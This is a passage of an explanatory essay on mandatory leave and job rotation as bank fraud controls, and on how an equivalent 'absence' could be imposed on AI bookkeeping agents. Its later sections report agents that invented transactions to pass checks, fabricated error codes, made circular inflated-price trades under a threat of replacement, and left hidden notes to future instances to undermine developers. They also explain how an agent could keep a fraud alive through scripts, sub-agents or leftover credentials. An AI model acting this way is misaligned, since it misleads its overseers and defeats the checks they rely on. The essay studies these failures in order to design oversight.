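India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has made mandatory leave a legal obligation. In a 2015 circular, it observed that banks were not implementing their leave policies effectively. It told them to send staff in sensitive posts, such as those in treasury departments and currency chests (stores of banknotes and coins), on leave once a year for "say 10 working days". Its *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) replaced that circular and made ten working days the minimum.

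The Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued the current rules in November 2025, as directions to commercial banks under its statutory powers. Each bank's board must approve a policy for listing sensitive posts. Employees in those posts must take at least ten consecutive working days of leave every year, and the bank must not warn them in advance.

Unannounced leave, which the Federal Reserve doesn't ask for, takes away one of a thief's best defences, the chance to prepare. A lapping clerk who learns of the leave on the morning it begins has no time to cover gaps early or write off the missing sum, unless the clerk has kept the scheme ready for an absence all year. Keeping it ready means covering every gap well before its deadline, which takes more false postings to hide the same theft.

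The Indian rule on access is looser in one respect, because employees on leave keep their corporate email. They lose every other physical and virtual resource connected with their work, but they could still email a colleague and ask them to post a transaction. The directions on leave have no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's rule against carrying out an absent employee's instructions.

The Reserve Bank of India is stricter about exceptions. Auditors must report breaches of the leave and rotation policies even when there seems to be a good reason. They must also comprehensively examine the decisions and transactions of anyone who has not taken leave or changed posts as the policy requires. A trader in Kerviel's position could still have given his manager a sympathetic reason for not taking leave, but the auditors would then have had to examine his trades.

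## How well does enforced absence expose fraud by people?

Firms with mandatory leave or job rotation lost about half as much per fraud as firms with neither, according to ACFE's 2026 study. But the study can't show that leave or rotation caused the smaller losses. Individual cases show how an absence can expose a fraud, and two studies of bank loan officers help explain why the person who takes over the work would report a problem.

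### The 2026 figures

ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and to say which of 18 controls each organisation had when the fraud took place. They described 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. ACFE treats job rotation and mandatory vacation as a single control, which was present in 27% of cases.

| | With leave or rotation | Without |
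|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $65,000 | $128,000 |
| Median time before detection | 8 months | 12 months |

Losses were 49% lower where mandatory leave or job rotation was in place, and the fraud ended a third sooner. Only four other controls were associated with a larger reduction in losses: management review, data monitoring, a code of conduct and surprise audits.

Small organisations seldom use leave or rotation for this purpose. Of those with fewer than 100 employees, 8% had the control, compared with 32% of larger ones. A small office may have nobody else who can do the absent person's work.

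Most organisations changed their controls after the fraud. Of those that did, 22% introduced leave or rotation, and another 18% modified an existing policy. These organisations evidently thought leave or rotation would help, but their decisions do not show that it does.

ACFE also asked about warning signs in the thief's behaviour. Frauds by people who had refused to take vacations had a median loss of $250,000, against $104,000 for all cases. The larger loss is consistent with large schemes needing more attention than small ones, as the arithmetic of lapping suggests. It is weak evidence for this, however, because frauds by people with a "wheeler-dealer" attitude had the same $250,000 median loss, and that attitude has nothing to do with staying at one's desk.

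Trust and seniority might also explain the figure. The median loss was $200,000 for thieves who had worked for the organisation for more than ten years and $50,000 for those who had been there for less than one. Owners and executives stole more than nine times as much as ordinary employees. Long-serving and senior people may also find it easier to refuse a holiday. The study covers only people who committed fraud, so a bank can't use it to work out how many employees who never take a holiday are honest.

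### What else could explain the difference?

ACFE's figures can't separate the effect of mandatory leave from that of rotation, and the studies of loan officers discussed below are about rotation. A bank could isolate the effect of mandatory leave by assigning leave dates at random, then comparing the irregularities it discovers in the work of employees who are away with those it discovers in the work of employees who are not.

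The survey also records whether the organisation had the control, but the thief may not have been subject to it. A bank might require yearly leave for its traders but not for a purchasing manager who takes kickbacks.

The figures also don't show how many thieves were away when their frauds were discovered. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so customers and vendors together exposed about 14% of all the frauds. Some of these customers and vendors may have complained while the thief was on holiday, and others while the thief was at work but failed to satisfy them.

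A bigger problem is that firms with one control tend to have others. ACFE compares organisations that have a control with those that lack it, one control at a time, without adjusting for the others. Organisations with a code of conduct had a 50% lower median loss, a slightly larger difference than for leave or rotation. A code can't reveal a false ledger entry, and having a code seems unlikely to halve a firm's losses. The 12% of organisations without a code probably had weaker management in other ways too.

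Suppose, all the same, that each of the five largest reductions were the separate effect of one control. A firm with all five would then lose

1 − (0.45 × 0.47 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.51) ≈ 97%

less than a firm with none. It is more likely that the five figures partly measure the same thing, namely how well the organisation is run.

Organisation size alone can't explain the lower loss. ACFE divides organisations into four groups by number of employees, and the median loss in each group is between $100,000 and $126,000. If leave and rotation made no difference within any group, the median for organisations that use them would also fall in that range, whatever their mix of sizes, but it was $65,000.

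Industry might explain some of the shorter duration. In banking and financial services, the median fraud lasted eight months, the same as in organisations with leave or rotation. Banks are more likely than most firms to have these policies, because banking supervisors ask for them, and they may discover frauds sooner for other reasons, such as more frequent audits. But the median loss in banking was $100,000, close to the figure for all cases, so a large share of banks among the organisations with these policies wouldn't explain their lower losses.

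The survey can understate how useful leave is, because examiners can describe only frauds that somebody discovered. Suppose two employees at different companies each steal $10,000 a month. One works for a bank whose leave policy exposes her after eight months, and the survey records a loss of $80,000. The other's employer has no leave policy and never discovers the theft, so the survey records nothing.

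The omission can also skew the figures in the opposite direction. Leave does little against kickbacks, so a firm with a strict leave policy may be losing large sums to a kickback scheme that never enters the survey. The survey also leaves out frauds that the policy deterred. The figures can't show which effect is larger.

The difference in losses is still some evidence in favour of leave and rotation, because it is large and neither firm size nor industry accounts for it, but it is poor evidence of how much either control would save a particular firm.

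### A fraud that came to light during an illness

Gangadai Azim, who had worked for a Manhattan bank since about 1988, fell ill and took leave in January 2021. In April, prosecutors charged her with stealing about $1.7 million over twelve years. In *Bank Employee Arrested For Defrauding Her Employer Of $1.7 Million*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said she had concealed the scheme "until an absence from work led to its discovery".

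The criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Gangadai Rampersaud Azim* (2021), from the same U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a scheme much like lapping. When a client repaid a loan, Azim took the money and changed the loan's due date so the books still showed a debt. When the new date arrived, she entered a fictitious loan and used its proceeds to pay off the old one, which left her with another false debt to deal with later.

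On 21 January 2021, while Azim was away, the bank took $80,200 from a client's account to repay a loan that was falling due. The client objected that it had paid in 2019. The bank reviewed all its outstanding loans of this type and found 14, worth more than $1 million, with no supporting documents. Azim had apparently extended the dates of five more, worth over $706,000, which the clients had already repaid.

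She pleaded guilty on 28 June 2021 to one count of conspiring to commit bank fraud, according to News India Times' *Bank employee in New York pleads guilty to defrauding employer* (2021). In March 2022 a judge sentenced her to 24 months in prison and ordered her to pay $1,685,723 in restitution, as the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Bank Employee Sentenced To 24 Months For Defrauding Her Employer*. She also had to forfeit $1,523,431.

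An outsider exposed this fraud, and the complaint doesn't mention any suspicion among her colleagues before the client objected. The bank required one person to enter a transaction and another to verify it, but the second person seems to have added little, since other employees had verified all 14 fictitious loans "without any significant further review".

The nineteen false debts averaged about $90,000 each. A clerk at the timber wholesaler who hid the same total among $1,000 invoices would have about 1,700 gaps to cover. Azim had far fewer deadlines and could probably have taken a holiday when no loan was about to fall due, but she couldn't choose when to fall ill. Her illness helped the bank in much the same way as the unannounced leave that India requires, because it left her little time to prepare. She had entered the last fictitious loan on 12 January, nine days before the bank debited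 the client.

The complaint doesn't show whether the bank had a leave policy or how much leave Azim had taken since 2008. If she had never been away for long, the case is good evidence for mandatory leave. If she had taken two weeks every summer, about a dozen planned absences had failed to expose the scheme before an unplanned one did.

*Vacations* (Zavoina, 2021), a briefing for Oklahoma bankers, describes a fraud that was discovered when a bank employee took a rare vacation. She handled car dealers' finance and had worked at the bank for more than 20 years. Her accounts were tedious to check, and auditors tended to accept her explanations. While she was away, the employee who filled in for her asked questions that nobody else could answer, and the bank found that it couldn't reconcile well over $100,000.

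Zavoina gives no names or dates and was not at the bank, so this is only an anecdote. He also discusses Azim's case and that of a teller in Arkansas who took $285,125 over about twelve years, but he doesn't say that an absence exposed the teller. Writers explaining the value of leave naturally choose cases in which it worked. A thief whose scheme survived two weeks of leave would seldom make a good example, and might never be discovered.

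### A trader who kept trading on holiday

John Rusnak traded currencies for Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. He had lost about $691 million by the time his employers discovered his fraud in February 2002. The law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and the consultancy Promontory Financial Group investigated for the banks' boards. They found in their *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) that the bank let Rusnak keep trading from his computer while he was on vacation. This defeated the purpose of the two-week rule. Allfirst didn't control remote access to its systems, and nobody checked the monitoring that did exist.

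Rusnak hid his losses with false options. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a set price up to a certain date. Rusnak would enter two at once, recording one as sold to a bank in Tokyo or Singapore and the other as bought from the same bank for the same price. Since the two payments cancelled out, no money had to move. The option he had supposedly sold expired that day and disappeared from the books. The other stayed on the books as a valuable asset for about a month, and then he replaced it.

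Rusnak could have left the options alone for two weeks if none expired in that time, but he also had to keep the daily estimate of his possible losses low. He did this by claiming to have made late-day trades that reduced his risk, and staff from Allied Irish found such claims on 52 of the 58 days they sampled. The employee who calculated the estimate used a spreadsheet that took these figures from Rusnak's own computer.

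Without access, he couldn't have kept these figures up to date, and the estimate might have gone over his limit within days. This is only a guess, because he sometimes left the same false figure in place for three days without anyone noticing. So the case doesn't show that two weeks without a log-in would have exposed him.

A stand-in at Allfirst would also have struggled to expose Rusnak's fraud. The bank's only other currency trader sat next to him and, from June 2001, reported to him. The investigators listed this trader's failure to notice or report Rusnak's activity among the missed opportunities. Rusnak's manager defended him whenever other departments asked questions, and some staff wrote at the time that Rusnak threatened to get people fired from the back office, which processes trades. An employee who covered his desk for two weeks and found something odd would have had to report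 it to a manager inclined to take Rusnak's side.

Enquiries to other banks would have been more effective. In August 2000 Allfirst's auditors checked 25 transactions, of which only one was a currency option. It was genuine, although about half of the 63 currency options on the books were false. If half are false, the probability that a check of k options includes at least one false one is

1 − 0.5ᵏ.

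This gives 50% for one option, 75% for two and about 97% for five. The auditors could have made these checks while Rusnak was at his desk, and a stand-in could have made them while he was away. The scheme collapsed after a back-office supervisor insisted on confirming such trades with the Asian banks.

The investigators had only 30 days, and Rusnak refused to speak to them, so they called their report preliminary.

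### Why a stand-in would report a problem

A stand-in who notices a false entry still has to decide whether to report it. Training may help people recognise fraud, and ACFE claims that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip. Its evidence is that 71% of employees who reported a fraud had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so roughly two thirds of the tips would have come from trained people even if training made no difference.

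Self-interest may matter more. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied loan officers at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer managed the bank's loans to a group of small and medium-sized companies and recommended how much to lend to each. Every month, the officer also rated each company's ability to repay, from 1 (the lowest risk) to 5. A poor rating could suggest that the officer had managed the loan badly, so officers had a reason to hide bad news.

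The bank's policy was to move a company to a different officer after about three years. It also moved companies that had run into trouble, so comparing all the companies that changed officers with those that didn't would be misleading. Hertzberg and colleagues therefore looked at what happened as each officer approached three years with a company. That date depended on when the officer had taken over, not on how the company was doing. They also compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same companies at the same time.

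During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than the other banks' and worse at predicting default. At the end of the second year, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1, once the researchers controlled for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, with a successor about to take over, the officers had started to report bad news, and the difference in likelihood of default between the two ratings was 28 percentage points.

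Two further comparisons support this explanation. The ratings also improved in relationships that the bank didn't end on schedule, so the prospect of rotation was enough to improve them. A second set of ratings, which a computer calculated from financial data, showed no such change in the third year. If the companies themselves had changed, these ratings should have changed too.

Hertzberg and colleagues had no data on pay, so they measured an officer's career by the loans the bank gave her to manage. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed 15% fewer companies. If she did not report the problem and her successor exposed it, the damage to her career was two to four times as great. The successor could report bad news in her first six months without harming her own career, but after that a downgrade counted against her as well.

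These numbers give a rough idea of when an officer should own up. Let c be the cost to her career if she reports the problem herself, k × c the cost if her successor exposes it, and p the probability that the successor will do so. Hiding the problem costs her p × k × c on average, so she does better to report it when

p > 1/k.

With k between two and four, she should report the problem if the chance of exposure is above a threshold between 25% and 50%, depending on k. This assumes that she cares only about her career and that nothing else will reveal the problem. If she expects her successor to keep quiet, p is zero and she has no reason to speak up.

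The reasoning applies less well to theft. A thief who confesses will probably lose her job, just as she would if a successor exposed her, so k is close to 1 and she is better off confessing only if exposure is almost certain. Rotation is therefore unlikely to make her confess, though it might deter her from stealing or prompt her to write off the missing money before she moves.

The study is more informative about the successor, who has a strong incentive to examine the work soon after taking over. For about six months she can blame her predecessor for any problems she finds, but after that she is held responsible for them. Hertzberg and colleagues also checked whether new officers exaggerated bad news to make themselves look good. The ratings of outgoing and incoming officers predicted default equally well, which suggests that the new officers didn't exaggerate.

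Someone who covers a desk for two weeks has less at stake than someone rotated into the job, because the usual employee will come back and take responsibility for the work again. The stand-in may prefer to leave an awkward question for that employee, especially if the two will keep working together. If this is right, rotation gives people a better reason to report problems than leave does, though the study didn't compare the two.

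Predictable timing also matters. The officers knew roughly when their successors would arrive, and downgrades were ten times more likely in the third year than after the rotation, so much of the benefit came before anyone moved. A bank that counted only the problems its new officers discovered would greatly underestimate what rotation had achieved. Unannounced moves are better for catching a thief unprepared, but they would give an officer with an embarrassing loan no date by which to own up.

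### When nobody can tell whose fault it was

Rotation can also make people careless about work that somebody else will finish. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied crop loans at a state-owned bank in India. The farmers kept no financial records and paid no taxes, so loan officers had to judge, for example, whether a farmer was honest and had friends who would help after a bad harvest. The officers' managers and successors could not easily check these judgements.

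The bank moved its officers to new posts after about three years (33 to 39 months in practice). Every crop loan came due in full after twelve months, so an officer could tell which loans would fall due after she had left. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected time in the post were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans. The increase was 18% for loans made in the last three months and 22% for those made in the last month.

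Bhowal and colleagues argue that both officers neglected these loans. If a farmer defaulted, the outgoing officer could say her successor had failed to collect the money, and the successor could say the loan had been bad from the start. The bank could not tell who was right, so neither officer had much reason to make an effort.

Officers probably chose borrowers less carefully when they expected to hand the loans over. Some loans were due to be handed over but stayed with the original officer because the bank moved her late. These also performed worse than loans that officers had always expected to keep until the end, and the disruption of changing officers can't explain this because the loans never changed hands. The evidence that incoming officers contributed to defaults is weaker. Among loans that did change hands, defaults increased with the time that the new officer had been in charge,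 which may mean that new officers were slow to chase repayment.

Loans from officers whom the bank moved early, for administrative reasons, defaulted less than those from officers who left on schedule. Officers who don't know they are about to leave can't plan to neglect their last loans. This result gives some support to unannounced rotation, but the researchers call it suggestive at best because they didn't know the full reasons for the early moves.

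The bank did have one reliable record, which showed whether a farmer had defaulted before. A successor could look up an earlier default and report that the officer had ignored it. Officers near the end of their time in a post were less likely than new arrivals to lend to previous defaulters. Rotation made officers more careful in this respect, as it had in Argentina.

The two studies are therefore compatible. The companies in Argentina had loan documents and paid interest regularly, so a new officer had evidence that a problem predated her appointment. Crop loans left almost no such evidence.

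Bookkeeping fraud usually leaves evidence that dates from before the employee's absence. At the timber wholesaler, the remittance advice and the false posting behind Birch's complaint both date from before the clerk's leave. In Azim's case, the bank's records showed when someone had used her username and password to enter each fictitious loan, so whoever was covering for her could not have been to blame.

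This protection depends on people using only their own log-ins. Investigators at Allfirst found that some employees shared passwords, which makes it harder for a stand-in to prove that someone else made an entry. Kickbacks are also hard to prove, even when the records are good. Whether a supplier is worth its price is a matter of judgement, and a stand-in who questions it may only make an enemy.

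### What collusion takes away

A stand-in gains by reporting a fraud only if she had no part in it. If she helped with it or took a share of the money, reporting it would expose her too, so she has the same reason as the thief to hide it, and she knows what to hide.

The complaint against Azim alleges that she exchanged emails about the scheme with an unnamed colleague at the bank. In August 2019 Azim entered a transfer of about $7,725 to a recycled clothing company in Canada, and the colleague appears to have verified it. Three days later Azim received an email from the company's account saying that the company had sent her $7,650. The email was also sent to an address that appears to be the colleague's. The check by a second employee had not stopped most of the money from going to Azim.

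If that colleague was an accomplice and had been covering Azim's work in January 2021, the scheme might have survived her illness. The colleague could have entered another fictitious loan before the old one fell due, and the client would have had no reason to complain. Employers can reduce this risk by choosing the stand-in themselves, preferably from another team. A trader's assistant is often the obvious stand-in, but may have entered some of the false trades, as Kerviel's did.

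Fear can have a similar effect on someone who gets nothing from the fraud. The Allfirst employee responsible for confirming Rusnak's options with the Asian banks let many of them through unconfirmed, and the investigators concluded that Rusnak had bullied or cajoled him. They found no firm evidence that anyone else in the department knew about the fraud. To confirm the trades, staff would have had to phone Asia in the middle of the night and probably quarrel with Rusnak the next morning, and they believed that managers would side with the traders.

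## What would count as an absence for an AI agent?

An AI agent is absent only when it can't change the books or answer questions about them through anything it runs, has written or can log in to. The absence must also last long enough for customers, banks and counterparties to notice a problem in the ordinary course of business. Shutting down one instance doesn't meet either condition by itself.

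### Would an agent have to tend a false entry?

Suppose an AI agent takes over the timber wholesaler's postings and hides a $50,000 shortfall in fifty gaps, as the lapping clerk did. A dishonest manager may have told it to, or it may be covering a series of its own mistakes. The wholesaler still sends each customer a reminder on the tenth working day, so the agent has to make five false postings a day, as the clerk did. These deadlines depend on the billing system and the customers, not on who does the posting.

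The work is far easier for an agent, however. Kerviel's false trades added a heavy workload to his ordinary job, but an agent can make five extra postings in seconds, at any hour. It can also reply to every complaint within a minute, and its explanations may be fluent enough to satisfy most customers.

Managers can't treat overwork and refused holidays as warning signs of fraud in an agent, because constant work is normal for it and nobody offers it leave. The firm has to rely on records of what the agent did, which are useful only if the agent can't edit them. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that banks have been separating activity records from their agents for this reason.

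However fast an agent works, it is still limited by the number of payments that arrive. With eight a day, it can hide no more than the clerk's $80,000. It could cover its gaps early all year round, which would exhaust a clerk, but all fifty would still come to light within ten working days of its stopping. A scheme like Kerviel's has no such limit, because an agent with permission to enter trades could invent as many as it needed.

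An agent can also leave the upkeep of a fraud to a script, as Nelson did with his program at the New Orleans bank. Some current agents routinely write scripts. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran the farms, roasters and shops of a simulated coffee trade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra issued more than half of its trading commands through a Python script it had written, which accepted offers above a minimum price, paid due invoices and listed the remaining stock for sale. Nothing suggests that the script hid anything. But a similar script, set to run every morning, could keep moving a false debt from account to account after the firm had shut down the agent that wrote it.

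### What tests of bookkeeping agents have found

An agent's books can be wrong because of an error, a forced reconciliation or deliberate concealment. In an error, the agent tries to record what happened and gets it wrong. In a forced reconciliation, it makes an entry to make the totals agree, whether or not the entry describes anything real. In deliberate concealment, it acts to stop others from discovering an entry that it treats as false in its own reasoning or messages.

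AI agents make errors often enough that a firm should suspect an error first. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks written by accounting experts, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts. Mercor, the company behind the test, adds in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that a model may identify a discrepancy early in a task, then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry. An auditor who read the agent's log might take this for concealment, although the model may only have lost track of what it had found.

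The best-known evidence of forced reconciliation comes from AccountingBench, which Penrose Labs, a New York AI company, published in 2025. It is a vendor's own test, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered. The models had to close the books each month for a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' figures. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that later balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

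The models still kept passing the test's reconciliation checks. Readers in a Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the website frontpage, quoted Penrose's explanation that a model could pass by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. An invented transaction that balances the January accounts leaves the ledger wrong in February, when the agent faces another check and may invent another transaction. An agent could therefore end up maintaining a false ledger without planning to deceive anyone.

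Showing a model how far its totals are out may even encourage this. *FinBalance* (2026) asked six models to produce journal entries and a balance sheet from sets of documents, and to flag inconsistencies in them. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46% of the time. Giving models the differences between their balance sheet and the correct one raised the share of exact balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families, but smaller models became worse at identifying the inconsistencies, by between 13 and 52 points. An ordinary reconciliation also shows a bookkeeper the size of the difference, so a firm that judges an agent by whether its totals agree may learn less about what is wrong with the documents.

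Conflicting rules can have a similar effect. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), from JPMorgan's AI research group, describes agents that could not satisfy all their rules honestly. They made things up, such as error codes, and kept doing so once they had started. A posting agent would be in this position if it were told to close every month without an unexplained difference and never to refer a problem to a person. Letting the agent report a difference and keep it open would be a simpler remedy for this fault than mandatory leave.

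The clearest case of deliberate manipulation is in *CoffeeBench*. Sugiura and colleagues told the agents running two rival roasters that they would each be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, and neither would have to pay for 90 days. The firms traded at inflated prices in all three runs when Kimi K3.1 Pro or another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in none with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which refused.

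A second experiment set a target for profit instead of revenue. In one run, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and kept the kilogram it had bought in its accounts as stock worth $12,000. This profit would last only as long as nobody used the stock. A week later, one of the agents turned down orders from both retailers because roasting coffee for them would have used up the expensive kilogram first. Refusing those orders was a form of tending, because a stand-in who accepted them would have roasted and sold the coffee, turning the $12,000 into an expense.

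The simulation's rules allowed these trades, though, and the agents weren't hiding them from an auditor. The instructions left each agent free to decide how to reach its target. When the researchers added one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, the trades at inflated prices stopped. None of these tests shows an agent hiding a false entry for months from someone looking for it.

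### The supervisors' conditions, applied to an agent

The meaning of "absence" isn't obvious even for people. When New York's Department of Financial Services asked for comments on its leave guidance in 2022, some respondents wanted the department to define the word, according to Mondaq's *Required Absence Guidance Issued By New York Department Of Financial Services*. The Federal Reserve's conditions for an absence are more precise, and each has an equivalent for an agent.

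| Condition for an employee | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Stays away from the work | Stop every instance that can reach the ledger, and every sub-agent those instances have started |
| Has no electronic access | Revoke passwords, keys and tokens, and halt the agent's scheduled jobs |
| Can't act through colleagues | Cut its message channels and withhold its notes and stored memory from the stand-in |
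| Stays away until pending transactions clear | Wait for settlement dates, customer statements and a month-end |
| Has someone else do the daily work | Give incoming payments and queries to a stand-in |
| Gets a waiver only rarely, in writing | Log anything that stays active, who approved it and why |

Suspending one agent may not stop its work, because several agents may share it. An agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of a task, and firms also build separate agents for related duties. The catalogue in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one finance agent that prepares accruals (entries for costs the firm has incurred but not yet recorded), another that clears open items on ledger accounts according to matching rules, and others that match invoices between companies in the same group. If the wholesaler suspended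 only its posting agent, a clearing agent could keep matching later payments to older debts. The lapping would continue if the posting agent had written or changed the matching rules before it was suspended.

Even a brief return can undo much of an absence. Suppose the wholesaler overlooks one instance that still has a valid token, and that instance works for a minute on the evening of the fifth day. By then, 25 customers have received false reminders, and the stand-in has posted 40 new payments to the right accounts. The overlooked instance moves 25 of those payments to the 25 accounts that are still waiting for a reminder, which a clerk with a laptop could also do, but not in a minute. The customers who made the payments now appear to owe money, but their reminders aren't due until the third week. No gaps are therefore exposed in the second week, and the total for the two weeks is 25 instead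 of 50.

The jobs that send reminders and statements to the wholesaler's customers should keep running during the absence. If an engineer stops every automatic job in the accounts department, customers receive neither and have no reason to complain. Before the absence begins, somebody other than the agent should check that the list of recipients is complete, since an agent with access to the job could have removed customers whose accounts it was using.

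The agent must also lose control of the inbox, including any automatic replies it has set up. Otherwise Birch, who paid on 16 March, might complain and receive an automatic reply promising a correction within a fortnight, without anyone at the wholesaler reading the complaint.

While an agent is absent, a person or another agent has to post payments as they arrive. The absent agent could clear two weeks of unposted payments within minutes of its return, but that would give every payment and every complaint back to the agent whose work the firm wanted to check. Whether a stand-in that is a copy of the same model would report what it found is a separate question.

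Suspending an agent is easier than sending an employee on leave in that the firm can do it between two actions. The agent gets no warning and has no time to write off the missing money. India's unannounced leave is also meant to surprise the employee, but a clerk on leave can still remember what needs covering up and try to reach a colleague.

Exceptions are likely to be technical. For example, payroll may also depend on the agent's token, and an engineer may keep it active to avoid delaying salaries. The firm should record that decision, and its auditors should try the supposedly revoked credentials to see whether any still work.

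### How long the absence should last

An agent's absence has to last as long as the slowest outside check that the firm wants to rely on, however fast the agent works. An agent might do two weeks of a clerk's posting in an hour, but suspending it for an hour brings the fifty gaps only an eighth of a working day closer to their deadlines. By the earlier formula, 0.125/10, or 1.25%, of the gaps would come to light, which is less than one gap.

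Some of these checks, such as the review that Kerviel's accounting adjustments had to avoid, happen only at the end of the month. A fourteen-day absence that starts on a random date includes a month-end less than half the time (14/30.4 ≈ 46%). A firm that wants its month-end checks to expose something should therefore schedule the absence to include the close and the days just after it, when people ask questions about the results.

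In the coffee simulation, circular trades at inflated prices occurred in six runs out of twelve without a period-end check and in one out of twelve with it. The check was part of the main version of the profit experiment. When a run ended, the researchers revalued each firm's stock at recent market prices, so a kilogram bought for $12,000 lost nearly all its recorded value. This wasn't complete protection, because the two GPT-6 Astra agents responded by influencing the market price used in the revaluation. They stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

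The payment terms in the revenue experiment were longer still, at 90 days, so a two-week absence would end long before either firm had to pay $30,000. The stand-in could ask the other firm about the sale before then, but if that firm had agreed to the scheme, it would presumably confirm the sale. The trade would then come to light only when payment was due, or if somebody who knew what coffee normally costs saw the price.

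A bank can choose the length of an AI agent's absence to suit the agent's transactions instead of settling for two weeks. An agent has no holiday allowance or career to interrupt, so the bank could suspend it for three months every year, which would rarely be practical with a trader. The main drawbacks are that the bank has to run a stand-in and loses what the agent had learned.

### Notes left for a successor

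Clearing an agent's context is not enough to count as an absence, because developers build long-running agents to carry on without it. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests a model as a company's finance chief and resets its conversation history every month. The model carries on with the same plans because it can save notes. The five most recent appear automatically when the next month begins, and the model can search older ones by keyword.

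*CoffeeBench* works in a similar way. When a model's history filled 85% of the space available, the model summarized the business, its open commitments and the lessons it had learned, then continued from that summary. Claude Opus 5.5 also kept a memo with bill due dates, cash forecasts and the next day's tasks. Such notes are sensible for any manager, but a lapping agent would need much the same information about which accounts have gaps and when each must be covered.

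A file that the stand-in loads when it starts can work like an absent employee's instructions to colleagues. An example is the note that called Hart's missing $4,000 a timing difference. Even an honest stand-in will not look into the difference if it accepts that explanation.

Some evidence suggests that a model may leave notes for this purpose. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tested an early version of the model. Apollo found cases of the model leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself, as part of efforts to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

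The tests were artificial. Most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the early version tested had a serious fault that made it too ready to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic did not have results from the same tests for the final version, but believed from its own similar tests that the model behaved roughly like others in use. The finding shows that one model could leave such notes when its instructions pushed it towards scheming, but not how often an accounting agent would do so.

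A note also has no effect unless a successor acts on it. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes another passage from the system card, about tests in which the model believed it had already begun a serious attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers. The model generally continued the attempt. Anthropic attributed this to the model deferring too much to its user, which in these cases was a past instance of itself. A conscientious employee who finds a colleague's unfinished fraud has reason to distrust everything in the file, but a model that treats its predecessor's notes as instructions from a user may carry on with the next task.

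Withholding the notes prevents this, but it also deprives the stand-in of legitimate knowledge. The old agent may have learned that Alder pays two invoices with one transfer, or that Corran is disputing a delivery. Public Accountant gives an example from Digits, an accounting software company, in which an Uber charge on the company card may need different treatment from one that belongs in the cost of goods sold. Without such knowledge, the stand-in will make mistakes. If it misposts one payment in twenty, it will create four false debts among the eighty payments of a two-week absence. Four is a small number compared with fifty hidden gaps, but if the old agent had hidden only one, the wholesaler would have five discrepancies to investigate, four of them caused by the stand-in. The dates of the entries would help to separate them, because the stand-in can't have made a posting from before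 the absence began.

A firm can reduce these extra mistakes by having a person sort the notes. Facts that the stand-in can check against source records, such as payment terms and contact details, could go into a handover file, but conclusions such as "no action needed" should not. The firm should also copy all the notes for its auditors before it suspends the agent. If the stand-in reports that Hart's account is $4,000 out and the old notes contain an explanation for the difference, the auditors will know to test that explanation. Sorting takes time, and a carefully worded note could pass for a fact, so for the most sensitive accounts it may be safer to withhold all the notes and accept the extra mistakes.

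### What supervisors have proposed for agents

As of the end of November 2026, no financial supervisor or audit body appears to have proposed mandatory leave or rotation for AI agents. The existing rules refer to employees. A bank that replaces a clerk with an agent may therefore lose the yearly absence from that post without anyone deciding that the absence was no longer needed.

US supervisors have only recently started to deal with AI agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the OCC revised their guidance on managing model risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that they left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, which sets no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls it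 the first framework from a federal bank regulator to deal specifically with AI.

The framework does cover several parts of an absence. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, it deals with limits on what a system may access, records that let a bank reconstruct the system's actions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse harmful actions. A bank would use these procedures once it knew that something had gone wrong, whereas mandatory leave applies every year to employees nobody suspects. But a bank that can suspend an agent in an emergency already has much of what it needs to do so routinely.

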